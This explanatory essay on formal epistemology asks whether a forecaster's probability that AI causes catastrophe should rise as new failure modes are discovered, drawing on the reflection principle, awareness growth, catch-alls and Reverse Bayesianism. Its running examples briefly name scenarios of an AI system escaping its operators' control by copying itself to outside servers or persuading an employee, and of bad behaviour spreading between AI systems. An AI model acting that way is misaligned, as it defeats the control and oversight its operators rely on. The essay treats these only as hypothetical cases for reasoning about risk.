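# The reflection principle, unforeseen AI failure modes and the probability that AI causes catastrophe

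## The question and the ideas behind it

The reflection principle is a norm of rational belief on which a person's present probability for a claim should equal the probability she expects to give it later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the proposition that AI causes catastrophe (C). She keeps a list of ways this could happen, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control or helping someone build a pathogen. The list has grown over the past five years, and she expects people to think of more failure modes in the coming year. Each addition will be one more way for C to come true, so she supposes that her probability will rise too. Can she rationally expect to give C 15% in a year while giving it 10% today?

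There is an argument that she may not. She can already assess C, whatever scenarios people later discover in which it would be true, so if she expects to give it a probability of 15% next year, it seems she should give it 15% now. This argument draws on the reflection principle, which philosophers have disputed since the 1980s, and on a separate literature, much of it by economists, about possibilities that people have not thought of.

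### Credence and expected credence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody has credences in everything, but in the standard theory, as the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson present it in *Beyond Uncertainty*, the propositions on which a person has an opinion form an algebra. An algebra is closed under "not", "and" and "or", so if it contains A and B, it also contains not-A, "A and B" and "A or B". A contradiction gets credence 0 and a tautology gets 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

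Suppose that the forecaster's algebra rests on just two simple propositions, C and the proposition that a leading AI system will fail a safety test next spring. Together they make four detailed possibilities, to which she gives these credences:

| | C | not C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system fails the test | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| The system passes the test | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

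Her credence in every other proposition in the algebra follows from these four by addition. Her 10% for C, for example, is 0.06 plus 0.04.

After the test, her credence in C will be 0.06/0.20, or 30%, if the system fails and 0.04/0.80, or 5%, if it passes. Her expected credence is the average of these two, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is: 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10, the same as her present credence. An expected credence need not be a likely one. She is certain not to be at 10% after the test, and there is an 80% chance that her credence will fall. Whether she may expect to be at 15% next year is a question about this kind of weighted average.

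### Van Fraassen's principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in a 1984 article, *Belief and the Will*, and came back to it a decade later. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, restates the original version, with P for a person's present credence and p_t for her credence at a later time t:

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x

Under the reflection principle, if a person supposes that she will later have credence x in a claim A, her credence in A under that supposition should be x. For example, if a forecaster supposes that next year she will think it 15% likely that AI causes catastrophe, then under that supposition she should treat it as 15% likely now. In effect, she treats her later self as an expert.

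The expectation form takes one more step. By the ordinary rules of probability, her credence in A is the sum, over every value x that her later credence might take, of P(p_t(A) = x) × P(A | p_t(A) = x). The conditional form lets her replace the last factor with x, which gives

P(A) = Σ x · P(p_t(A) = x)

The right-hand side is her expected credence in A. The step assumes that she is sure to have some precise credence at the later time, and van Fraassen points out that real people's credences are often vaguer. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle in roughly this second form from the start.

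By 1995 van Fraassen was defending the reflection principle with the example of a weather forecaster, because he no longer wanted to rest the case on bets that lead to a sure loss. At six in the evening the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain for the next day. He has a manual for revising the forecast overnight, and someone who works through it finds that every possible run of overnight data leads to a morning figure below 20%. The evening forecast is supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one, so by his own procedures it is too high, and he can recognize this without waiting for new data. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of the opinions she thinks she may come to hold, which he calls the General Reflection Principle.

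That sounds weaker than the expectation form. The AI forecaster might foresee later credences from 5% to 30%, averaging 15%, and her present 10% would lie inside that range despite differing from the average. Van Fraassen derives the expectation form by applying the general principle to the value of a particular quantity, which can be pictured as a bet. The bet lapses unless next year's credence in C is exactly 15%. If it is, she wins 85 cents if C is true and loses 15 cents if C is false. A year from now she will value this bet at zero whatever she then thinks of C, because either it has lapsed or her credence is 15% and the bet is worth 0.15 × 85 − 0.85 × 15 = 0. Every later valuation she can foresee is zero, so her present valuation must be zero too. It is zero only if her present credence in C, on the supposition that next year's will be 15%, is also 15%. The same reasoning works for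 any other figure, which establishes the conditional form, and the expectation form follows from that.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on the risk of AI catastrophe, applied the idea to that risk in 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. In one of his examples, a person is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She thinks she would put the probability of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her probability today is 18%. But if she actually met such a system, her probability would be 50%. Had she foreseen that reaction and trusted it, her probability today would have been 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 42%. The mistake could cost her money. She might agree now that, if GPT-6 proves frightening, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, but it would actually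 be worth $50 to her, and she would still have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith found much the same fault in one of his own estimates. He had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the advanced systems that would make it possible would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied a credence of about 8% in doom once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be considerably more worried than an 8% credence would warrant when he faced such systems, so he concluded, before they existed, that 5% was too low.

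The principle has well-known problem cases, which Briggs considers numerous. For example, Ulysses believes that steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but foresees that he will believe the opposite while the Sirens sing. He would be foolish to move his opinion halfway towards that later belief now. Van Fraassen replies that once Ulysses has lost control of his judgement, he no longer has an opinion of his own in the relevant sense. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle so that it covers only changes of mind that the person herself regards as reasonable. On either view, someone who expects their probability estimate to rise has a reason to raise it now only if they are willing to endorse the later figure.

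### Awareness growth

In these examples, the person already has the possibilities in mind. The forecaster knows what it would mean for the system to fail its test, and she has a credence that it will. New failure modes are different because she cannot say what they are.

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility when she could take it into account in her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They describe a conservationist in Australia who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She is 90% confident that the moth will eat the cactus. It has not occurred to her that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself. When this does occur to her, her awareness grows, even though she has not found out that the moth eats native plants. Awareness growth is coming to entertain a proposition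 that one had not entertained before, as distinct from learning that a familiar one is true.

In *Unawareness*, a survey of the formal work on the subject, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. People who face a risk can conceive of all the relevant contingencies and assign probabilities to them. Under what economists call ambiguity, people can conceive of all the contingencies but have difficulty assigning probabilities. People who are unaware cannot conceive of all the contingencies.

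Someone who revises her credences in the textbook way, by conditionalising (moving to the credences she already had on the supposition of what she has now learned), automatically satisfies the reflection principle, which is why the sum came out at exactly 10% in the safety test example. But she can conditionalise only on propositions in her algebra, and awareness growth changes the algebra. So when the forecaster hears of a failure mode she had never considered, conditionalising no longer guarantees that she satisfies the principle. The principle may still apply to her, because van Fraassen never thought that reason required people to respond to everything by conditionalising, and he valued reflection as a weaker condition for those who do not.

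Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it zero probability, as Li (2008) explains in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*. A person has to be aware of an event to give it zero. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, and she cannot give zero to both, since the two credences must sum to 1. In Li's example, an urn contains red, black and white balls, and a man, Alex, is unaware of the red ones. He can bet neither on "the ball is red" nor on "the ball is not red". He can bet on "the ball is black or white", and would presumably think it a safe bet, without realising that this is equivalent to betting against red. Similarly, a forecaster who has examined a failure mode and ruled it out has a credence of 0 in it and 1 in its negation, while a forecaster who has never heard of it has no credence in either.

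Li then distinguishes two kinds of unawareness, which bear more directly on the forecaster's 10%. Suppose Bob is considering a bet on rain and is unaware that there might be an earthquake. If he takes the bet to pay out whenever it rains, whatever else happens, Li calls his unawareness "pure". If he is assuming, without noticing, that the ground will stay still, Li calls it "partial". Similarly, the forecaster might give the same 10% either as her credence that AI causes catastrophe by any route, including routes she cannot describe, or as a figure she reached by going down her list, tacitly assuming that nothing off the list would happen.

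The forecaster does know that there are probably some missing routes. Li distinguishes this general knowledge from awareness of any particular event. For example, insurers in the 1970s were unaware that lead-based paint harmed people, but they could have been aware that they were missing something. Schipper makes the same point in terms of knowledge. A person may know that there are events she is unaware of, but for any specific event, she cannot know that she is unaware of it. The forecaster can therefore expect to hear of new failure modes without being able to say which ones.

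### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument against the expected rise runs as follows.

1. C is in the forecaster's algebra now. She understands the claim that AI causes catastrophe and has a credence in it, although her list of failure modes is incomplete.
2. C remains in her algebra after the discovery, with the same content.
3. She can form an expectation of her later credence in C without naming what people will discover.
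4. She regards her later, more aware self as at least as reliable a judge of C as she is today.

The conclusion is that she may not expect her credence in C to rise.

The reflection principle connects the premises to the conclusion. Suppose the forecaster thinks next year's discoveries are equally likely to leave her at 10% or take her to 20%. Her expected credence is then 15%, and by premise 3 she can have this expectation without naming any of the discoveries. By premises 1 and 2, all these figures are credences in the same proposition, C. Otherwise a gap between today's figure and next year's would be no more troubling than a gap between her credences in rain and in snow. Premise 4 lets her treat her later credences as she would an expert's, so she should give C 10% on the supposition that she will be at 10%, and 20% on the supposition that she will be at 20%. Since she thinks the two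 are equally likely, her credence today should be 15%. If she says 10% instead, her credences are inconsistent, and she has to change either today's figure or her forecast of next year's.

Van Fraassen did not design the principle for a changing algebra, so this use of it needs its own defence. Steele and Stefánsson defend it, under the name Awareness Reflection, for the case where greater awareness is the only change a person expects.

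Opponents can reject any of the four premises. One might deny premise 1 by saying that the forecaster's 10% was only ever her credence that AI causes catastrophe in one of the ways she has listed, which is a narrower claim than C. Others deny premise 2 because they hold that new scenarios change what people count as a catastrophe, so the words used to state C will express a different proposition next year.

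Conscious unawareness is knowing or suspecting that there are relevant possibilities one has not conceived. The objection based on it applies to premise 3. The forecaster knows that her list has gaps, but that knowledge may not give her any definite chances, such as the even chances above, from which to calculate an average. Anyone who distrusts the later estimate can challenge premise 4. A year spent reading about new ways for AI to go wrong might make her better informed about C, or it might mainly make her more frightened.

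## How a coarse proposition survives the discovery of new scenarios

Premise 2 is that C is still in the forecaster's algebra after people discover new failure modes, and that its content is the same as before. Whether C stays in the algebra depends on how the algebra changes when the forecaster's awareness grows. Whether its content stays the same depends on whether the word "catastrophe" keeps its meaning, which is a separate dispute.

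C is a coarse proposition, meaning it can come true in many ways that it does not list. Each of these ways is a sub-scenario, and the forecaster's failure modes are examples of them. If a new sub-scenario could overturn her whole set of possibilities, the set might no longer include her original claim.

### Refinement and expansion

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone who has been given a book and has not yet unwrapped it. The recipient thinks it could be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If it occurs to the recipient that the book could be a hardback or a paperback, the two possibilities become four. De Canson calls this orthogonal growth, because the new propositions are logically independent of the old ones. If the recipient instead realises that poems can be in verse or in prose, the growth is internal, because "poems"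 splits in two and "novel" stays as it was. Learning that short stories exist would be lateral growth, since a book of stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems.

The forecaster's awareness can grow in the same ways. Suppose her list has two entries, one for catastrophe through an AI system that escapes its operators' control and one for catastrophe through an engineered pathogen. She files each catastrophe under its main cause, so the entries are mutually exclusive. If it occurs to her that the AI system responsible might be either a public product or an unreleased prototype, both entries split and the growth is orthogonal. If she realises that a system could escape either by copying itself to outside servers or by persuading an employee to let it out, only the first entry splits and the growth is internal. If she then hears for the first time that automated military systems on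 two sides might escalate a false alarm into a nuclear war, the growth is lateral, because the new entry is incompatible with both old ones.

Orthogonal and internal growth are both cases of refinement, which is awareness growth that splits an old possibility into finer ones. Lateral growth looks like expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all those considered before. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with a tenant who is wondering whether to buy an apartment and has considered only whether her rent will go up. Her possibilities expand when she realises that the landlord might sell her current home, because then it would not be available at any rent. When she later realises that interest rates might change, her existing possibilities split into finer ones.

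Expansion is the more threatening kind for premise 2, because it means that the forecaster was spreading her credence over too small a set of possibilities. But the same discovery can be an expansion of one set and a refinement of another:

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sub-scenarios | Escape; pathogen | Escape; pathogen; military escalation | Expansion |
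| C and not C | C; not C | C through military escalation; C in some other way; not C | Refinement |

Military escalation is incompatible with everything on her list, but it is one way for C to be true. A new failure mode that fell short of catastrophe would be one way for not-C to be true. Every failure mode must fall under C or not-C, as long as C covers any catastrophe AI causes, not just the two entries on her list.

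If C does have this wider meaning, her algebra also contains the proposition "AI causes catastrophe, but through neither escape nor a pathogen", because it contains C, escape and pathogen and is closed under "not" and "and". That proposition is a kind of catch-all, which has the form "something other than the possibilities I have listed". Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sensibly have a credence in a catch-all.

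### The case against catch-alls

De Canson explains that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls because they think the whole space of possibilities represents a necessary truth. Necessary truths do not change when somebody has a new idea, so the space cannot grow. If a person thinks of short stories for the first time, the space must already have included them in the catch-all "something other than a novel or poems".

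It is hard to give this region a probability. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 that a catch-all is a hypothesis only "in a Pickwickian sense", because it lumps together everything nobody is taking seriously, including theories nobody has thought of. Richard Bradley, a philosopher of decision theory, asked in 2017 on what basis we could settle its probability when we know nothing about what it covers. Both preferred to do without a catch-all. Bradley defines a person's attitudes only over the possibilities she is aware of. Similarly, Abner Shimony had proposed in 1970 that scientists should calculate probabilities for each investigation within its own "local" universe of discourse.

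Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all hypothesis but leave its probability unspecified. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She is considering two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive. That result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about three in ten thousand if it is careless. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives the three hypotheses equal prior probabilities, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the tests.

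Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the new hypothesis as split off from the catch-all, and offer two ways of handling what is left. In the "vocal" version, the inspector writes the catch-all's prior probability as an unknown, τ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the prior probabilities of her listed hypotheses by 1 − τ. In the "silent" version, she gives the catch-all no probability, and all her other probabilities are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Either way, she can still compare the listed hypotheses. But Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the unknown values soon "infect" all the other probabilities, so she learns only what to believe if the truth is on her list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that their proposal also loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's probabilities will converge on the true hypothesis, and offered a revised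 version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

The same treatment could undermine the forecaster's 10%. Suppose she derived it from two theories of how AI will develop. She considers them equally likely, and C has a probability of 4% on one and 16% on the other. On the silent version, 10% is only her credence in C given that one of the two theories is true. On the vocal version, her credence in C is 0.10 × (1 − τ) + xτ, where τ is the probability that both theories are false and x is the unknown probability of C in that case. If τ were 0.2, the result could be anything from 8% to 28%. If τ is also unknown, it could be almost anything between 0 and 100%. She would then have a formula for her credence in C but no definite credence, contrary to premise 1.

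### De Canson's reply

De Canson thinks the case against catch-alls rests on a bad argument, which she calls the defectiveness argument. According to this argument, catch-alls are unintelligible because nobody can specify what they cover. Unintelligible propositions are intractable, because someone who does not know what a proposition covers cannot tell how her evidence bears on it, and so cannot give it a probability. And we should reject any project that relies on intractable propositions.

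She focuses on the step from unintelligible to intractable. If the man with the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it to him loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even though he cannot say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who has read Henri Poincaré on the many scientific theories that were in favour for a few years and then abandoned could reasonably be confident that the current theories in her field are wrong too, and that nobody has yet formulated the true one. In both cases the person has evidence about the catch-all without knowing its content.

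These examples show that evidence can bear on a catch-all, but it may not support a definite figure. The physicist, for instance, may have no grounds for choosing between 90% and 99%. Plenty of ordinary propositions have the same defect. Someone who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry, and de Canson points out that he may find the catch-all easier to judge than either. If we rejected every proposition whose probability is hard to settle, we would lose much of what people use Bayesian methods for. De Canson suggests that imprecise probabilities, which some Bayesians already use for hard cases, might also suit catch-alls.

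She also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. The man cannot list every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but he cannot list every novel either. He would recognise a book of the third kind, and he could give an example by pointing to the nearest one. Suppose a person with no training in physics hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two candidates for a fundamental theory. That person understands neither of them any better than "some other theory", even though only "some other theory" is a catch-all.

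Her own account starts from the rule that an algebra contains the negation of every proposition in it. If a person's algebra contains "novel or poems", it also contains "neither a novel nor poems". He needs this second proposition whether or not his awareness grows, just as anyone with a credence in rain needs a credence in no rain. The algebra also doesn't mark the proposition as a catch-all, because it records only the logical relations between propositions. One can describe the same two possibilities as "experimental" and "not experimental" or as "not conventional" and "conventional".

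De Canson concludes that there is no principled difference between lateral and internal growth. When the man learns about short stories, "other" splits into "stories" and a smaller "other", while "novel" and "poems" do not change. On what she calls the refinement view, all awareness growth is refinement, which means getting better at telling possibilities apart. If she is right, the first half of premise 2 follows, because a refined algebra keeps every proposition in the old one, including C.

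The hard case for de Canson is a man who is convinced that every possible book is a novel or a collection of poems, so he has no "other" category to split. She replies that he has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. Orthodox Bayesianism requires everyone to recognise all necessary truths, so it already has a well-known difficulty with people who make such mistakes, and she thinks he is another instance of it. That may be a fair defence of orthodoxy, but it leaves open how to describe what happens to him when he hears about short stories.

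### A space of possibilities that changes

The alternative is to let the space itself change. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson reply to an earlier draft of de Canson's paper. They agree that people can have credences in very abstract propositions and that abstractness is a matter of degree, but they find it hard to make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. To grasp it, a person would have to start from the complete set of possibilities, including some she cannot articulate, and take away the ones on her list. They also say that if rationality does require people to entertain catch-alls, this needs an argument, and they do not want to build it into the model from the start.

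In this model, a person's awareness context is the set of basic propositions she is aware of at a given time. A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each of these propositions, and her space contains every such assignment that she regards as consistent. Her algebra consists of the propositions she can form from that space. It contains the negation of each of its propositions, but that negation covers only the other possibilities in her own space. If a man thinks that every book is a novel or poems, "neither a novel nor poems" is a contradiction for him, so his algebra can be closed under negation without containing a catch-all for kinds of book he hasn't thought of. When he hears of short stories, a larger space replaces his old one.

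The two camps agree that a rational person's algebra contains complements, but they disagree about whether to take the complement within everything that is possible or within everything the person regards as possible.

Discovering new scenarios matters less for C, the proposition that AI causes catastrophe, than one might expect. Suppose the basic propositions are C, escape and pathogen. An open-minded forecaster allows four possibilities: catastrophe through escape, catastrophe through a pathogen, catastrophe through neither, and no catastrophe. Another forecaster unknowingly assumes that her list is complete, so she omits "catastrophe through neither". When both hear of military escalation, the open-minded forecaster can split "catastrophe through neither" into catastrophe through escalation and catastrophe through something else, while the other forecaster has to add a new possibility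 to her space.

Both of them have C in their algebra before and after the discovery. Steele and Stefánsson treat a proposition as a function that assigns a set of possibilities to each awareness context in which the proposition plays a role. C can therefore have different sets before and after the discovery and still be the same proposition. Strictly, the old and new spaces have no possibilities in common, because each new possibility assigns a truth value to one more basic proposition. No proposition could survive if it had to keep exactly the same set.

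Steele and Stefánsson suppose that, before anyone had thought of special relativity, physicists could already entertain the hypothesis that the measured speed of light does not depend on how fast the observer is moving. They think that a model of how the physicists themselves saw things should treat this as the same hypothesis before and after the theory. One might object that a proposition that picks out different possibilities is a different proposition, so the theory gave physicists a new hypothesis in the same words, but Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc.

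The forecaster who thought her list was complete is still in a worse position, because her unawareness was partial in Li's sense. C remains in her algebra, but her old credence in it depended on an assumption she now knows is false.

### Whether C needs a catch-all

The forecaster in the original example knows that her list has gaps. Steele and Stefánsson do allow someone like her a "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities she thinks she may have left out and need not cover every other way the world might be. They describe a policy-maker who is considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She would prefer to go ahead given any outcome she can describe, but she might still decide against it because of outcomes she cannot describe. A catch-all can also be local to one outcome. If she knows that geoengineering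 might cause severe smog, she can divide that outcome into smog with everything else as usual and smog with some further effect she cannot specify.

"AI causes catastrophe through neither escape nor a pathogen" is a local catch-all of this kind, confined to C, so both camps can accept its inclusion in her algebra.

C is not a catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn complain that a catch-all has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses", but C would keep its meaning even if the forecaster threw away her list of scenarios, whereas "something not on my list" would no longer tell her anything. C is more like "some unusual road incident occurs", a proposition from another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, in which someone is deciding whether to cycle to work. He can give it a probability without first considering specific incidents such as car crashes and swooping magpies.

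The doubts about catch-alls can still apply to C indirectly. Suppose the forecaster gives 4% to catastrophe through escape and 3% to catastrophe through a pathogen. If she gives C 10%, she is committed to giving 3% to catastrophe by some other route. Someone who thinks that nobody could have a definite credence in the unlisted routes can conclude that she shouldn't have a definite credence in C either. She can resist this conclusion if she has evidence about C that doesn't depend on the list, as the cyclist may know how often something strange happens on his route. If she can only assess C by adding up its sub-scenarios, she needs a figure for the unlisted ones first.

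C's survival does not determine what a forecaster's new credence in it should be, even if her original 10% was well founded. The physicists' hypothesis about the speed of light survived the arrival of special relativity, but their confidence in it changed. After the forecaster hears of military escalation, the rules of probability require only that her credence in C equal the sum of her credences in catastrophe through military escalation and catastrophe by other routes. She might give these 2% and 8%, which leaves C at 10%. She might keep 10% for the other routes and add 2% for military escalation, which raises C to 12%. Or thinking about military systems might remind her of a safeguard that works against many kinds of failure, so that she gives the two 1% and 6%, and C falls to 7%. All three responses are consistent, and to choose between them she would need a further norm, such as Reverse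 Bayesianism, the proposal that awareness growth should leave the ratios between old credences unchanged.

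## Whether a new scenario should change the probability of the coarse proposition

Some economists and philosophers think that a rational person who becomes aware of a new possibility should change her other credences as little as possible. If they are right, discovering a new failure mode should normally leave the probability of C unchanged, and a forecaster who expects to raise it with each discovery expects to make a mistake.

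### Keeping old credences in proportion

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced Reverse Bayesianism in 2013. Let P stand for a person's credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ for her credences afterwards. If A and B are incompatible propositions that she already entertained, and she gave neither of them a credence of 0, the rule is

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

As Steele and Stefánsson explain, this copies a feature of conditionalising, which changes a person's credences only as far as the evidence requires. Under reverse Bayesianism, a person who thinks of a new possibility should be similarly restrained. She has to give it some credence, but she should not favour one of her old possibilities over another in doing so.

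Richard Bradley adopted the rule in 2017 and illustrated it with tomorrow's weather, an example that Mahtani (2020) discusses in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*. A man thinks the day will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which gives him eight possibilities. If it occurs to him that the air might or might not be humid, each possibility splits in two. In Bradley's view, a credence of 0.2 in cold and cloudy weather should stay at 0.2, divided between the humid and dry versions. If it occurs to him instead that the day might be misty, and he takes mist to be incompatible with the other four kinds of weather, his old credences must shrink. For example, if he gave 0.4 to cold rain and 0.1 to cold snow, and he now gives mist 0.1 in total, they fall to 0.36 and 0.09, so cold rain remains four times as likely as cold snow.

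Bradley's general principle, Rigid Extension, covers both cases. A person's new credences, on the supposition that one of her old possibilities is true, should equal her old credences. In a refinement, one of the old possibilities must be true, so the supposition makes no difference and all her old credences stay the same. Bradley's reason is that discovering a finer way to divide the possibilities gives a person no grounds for revising her opinion of the undivided ones.

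This view of C is attractive because the forecaster who hears of military escalation has learned a more detailed way to describe some of the worlds in which AI causes catastrophe, not that there are more of them or that they are more likely than she thought. If her possibilities were simply C and not-C, Rigid Extension would keep her at 10%.

### The tenant and the coin

Mahtani uses a pair of examples to argue that no rule of this kind can be right in general. In The Other Tenant, a guest is staying in a flat that his friend Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower. He assigns probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord (LANDLORD) and 0.5 to the singer being Bob (BOB). Bob is the only tenant he has in mind, so he also assigns 0.5 to the singer being a tenant (TENANT). Then it occurs to him that the flat might have another tenant, who might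 be the one singing (OTHER).

Reverse Bayesianism rules this thought out. LANDLORD and TENANT started out equally probable and one of them must be true, so each has to stay at 0.5. LANDLORD and BOB also started out equally probable, so BOB has to stay at 0.5 too, which leaves 0 for OTHER. Once the guest thinks of a second tenant, he must therefore be certain that the second tenant was not singing. He could not correct this later by conditionalising, because conditionalising never raises a credence from 0.

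The sensible response is to take credence from both LANDLORD and BOB. If the guest gives 0.2 to OTHER and 0.4 each to LANDLORD and BOB, his credence in TENANT rises from 0.5 to 0.6. He is right to find this coarse proposition more probable, because he has thought of a new way for it to be true.

In The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. A woman watching has credence 0.5 in HEADS and 0.5 in TAILS. She believes the tails side always shows a lion, so she has credence 0.5 in LION, the proposition that the coin will land with a lion facing up. She then becomes aware that some ten pence coins show Stonehenge instead. She should lower her credence in LION to make room for STONEHENGE, the proposition that the coin will land with Stonehenge facing up, but keep her credence in TAILS at 0.5.

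The table gives possible credences for each case. Mahtani leaves open how much the new possibility should get.

| | Before | After | Coarse proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Other Tenant | LANDLORD 0.5, BOB 0.5 | LANDLORD 0.4, BOB 0.4, OTHER 0.2 | TENANT rises from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| The Other Tails | HEADS 0.5, LION 0.5 | HEADS 0.5, LION 0.4, STONEHENGE 0.1 | TAILS stays at 0.5 |

The guest and the woman start with the same numbers, and their propositions are logically related in the same way. A rule based only on the numbers and the logic must therefore treat TENANT and TAILS alike, and it will be wrong about one of them.

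Steele and Stefánsson had proposed such a rule in a draft. They restricted Reverse Bayesianism to pairs of propositions between which the discovery is neutral, for example because the new possibility rules out both. OTHER rules out both LANDLORD and BOB, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same while the probability of TENANT can rise, as it should. But STONEHENGE rules out both HEADS and LION, so under the draft rule their probabilities fall in proportion. If STONEHENGE has a probability of 0.2, the woman ends up 60% confident that a fair coin will land tails.

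In response to Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson added a second condition to Restricted Reverse Bayesianism, that Rigid Extension already holds for the two propositions in question. When both conditions hold, the ratio stays the same as a matter of logic, and Steele and Stefánsson say they do not intend the result as a substantive norm. The rule describes the situations in which old credences keep their proportions, but a forecaster cannot use it to work out whether she is in one. They also use the coin to argue against Rigid Extension. The woman's old possibilities were heads and lion. Conditional on one of these coming up, her new credence in LION is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, but Rigid Extension requires 0.5.

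### Distinctions that carry information

In Mahtani's examples, a person wrongly equates a coarse proposition with one of its instances. Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples that don't involve this mistake. In one, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had not thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to a possibility he was already aware of, that the two are just warm friends.

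Their other everyday example is a refinement, where Bradley's reason for leaving coarse credences alone should be strongest. Someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy realizes that the language might be simple or difficult. She believes that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she had given each genre 50%. She is now 80% confident that the language will be simple, and she puts the chance of a thriller at 70% if it is and 40% if it isn't. Her credence in a thriller then rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64%, even though she has no new evidence about the film.

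Steele and Stefánsson argue that she is doing more than correcting sloppy reasoning. She knew about the owner all along, but she could not have drawn the inference before she had the idea of language level. A new idea could likewise raise or lower the forecaster's credence in C. For example, she might know that most companies can switch off their AI systems within seconds, but never have distinguished catastrophes that unfold slowly enough for this to help from those that do not. Once she draws that distinction, what she already knew may lead her to lower her credence in C.

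Pettigrew gives another counterexample in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Someone who knows nothing about the politics of an acquaintance, Jan, assigns a probability of one third to each of three possibilities: that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He still has no idea how common any of the four positions is, so he assigns a quarter to each, which raises his credence that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. The person defends this change by saying that he would have started with quarters if he had known of all four positions.

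A natural objection is that ordoliberalism is a subcategory, so he should divide the liberals' third between the two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew doubts that probabilities in politics should be divided according to levels of classification. People can gain politically by getting their own position recognised as a main category, so the levels don't indicate how many people hold each view.

Even if Pettigrew is right about Jan, the method is a poor one for C. A forecaster who spread her credence equally over the possibilities she had in mind would begin at 50%, with C and not-C. If she divided C into escape and pathogen, she would move to two thirds, and with ten failure modes on her list she would reach 91%. She could lower the figure by dividing up the ways things might go well. Her credence would depend on which outcomes people had described in the most detail. Spreading credence equally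 is reasonable, if at all, only for someone with no other basis for an estimate, and a forecaster who says 10% must have had one.

Pettigrew also notes that some philosophers see no need for a rule about how credences should change, because they hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. On their view, the forecaster should ask what her evidence supports now that she can describe military escalation, and her earlier 10% is irrelevant.

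### How the forecaster reached her figure

The guest got 0.5 for TENANT from his probability for BOB, because Bob was the only tenant he had thought of. The woman with the coin started with 0.5 for TAILS, because the coin was fair, and assigned all of it to LION because she knew of no other design. When a new instance turns up, the guest has to recalculate his probability for TENANT, while the woman only has to divide the same 0.5 for TAILS differently.

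Two forecasters can reach the same figure for C in different ways. Suppose both give 4% to catastrophe through escape, 3% through a pathogen, 2% through military escalation and 9% to C. One judged each scenario separately and added up the results. The other started from a general estimate of 9% and divided it among the scenarios she could think of. She might have taken the 9% from a base rate, such as how often comparably powerful technologies have led to disaster, or from a general argument that people will build systems they cannot control, neither of which refers to a particular scenario.

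Both forecasters then think of a fourth scenario, in which bad behaviour spreads from one AI system to another until the systems that run a vital service fail together. Both judge it as likely as catastrophe through a pathogen.

| | Both, before | Summed estimate, after | General estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Pathogen | 3% | 3% | 2.25% |
| Military escalation | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
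| Spreading bad behaviour | not considered | 3% | 2.25% |
| C | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The summed estimate behaves like TENANT and the general estimate like TAILS. Rigid Extension would put the summed estimate of C at 11.7% rather than 12%, because it would reduce the probability of every old possibility, including not-C, by 3% of its former value. But a forecaster who judged the scenarios one at a time can take the whole 3% from not-C, since thinking of a new scenario gives her no reason to consider escape less likely.

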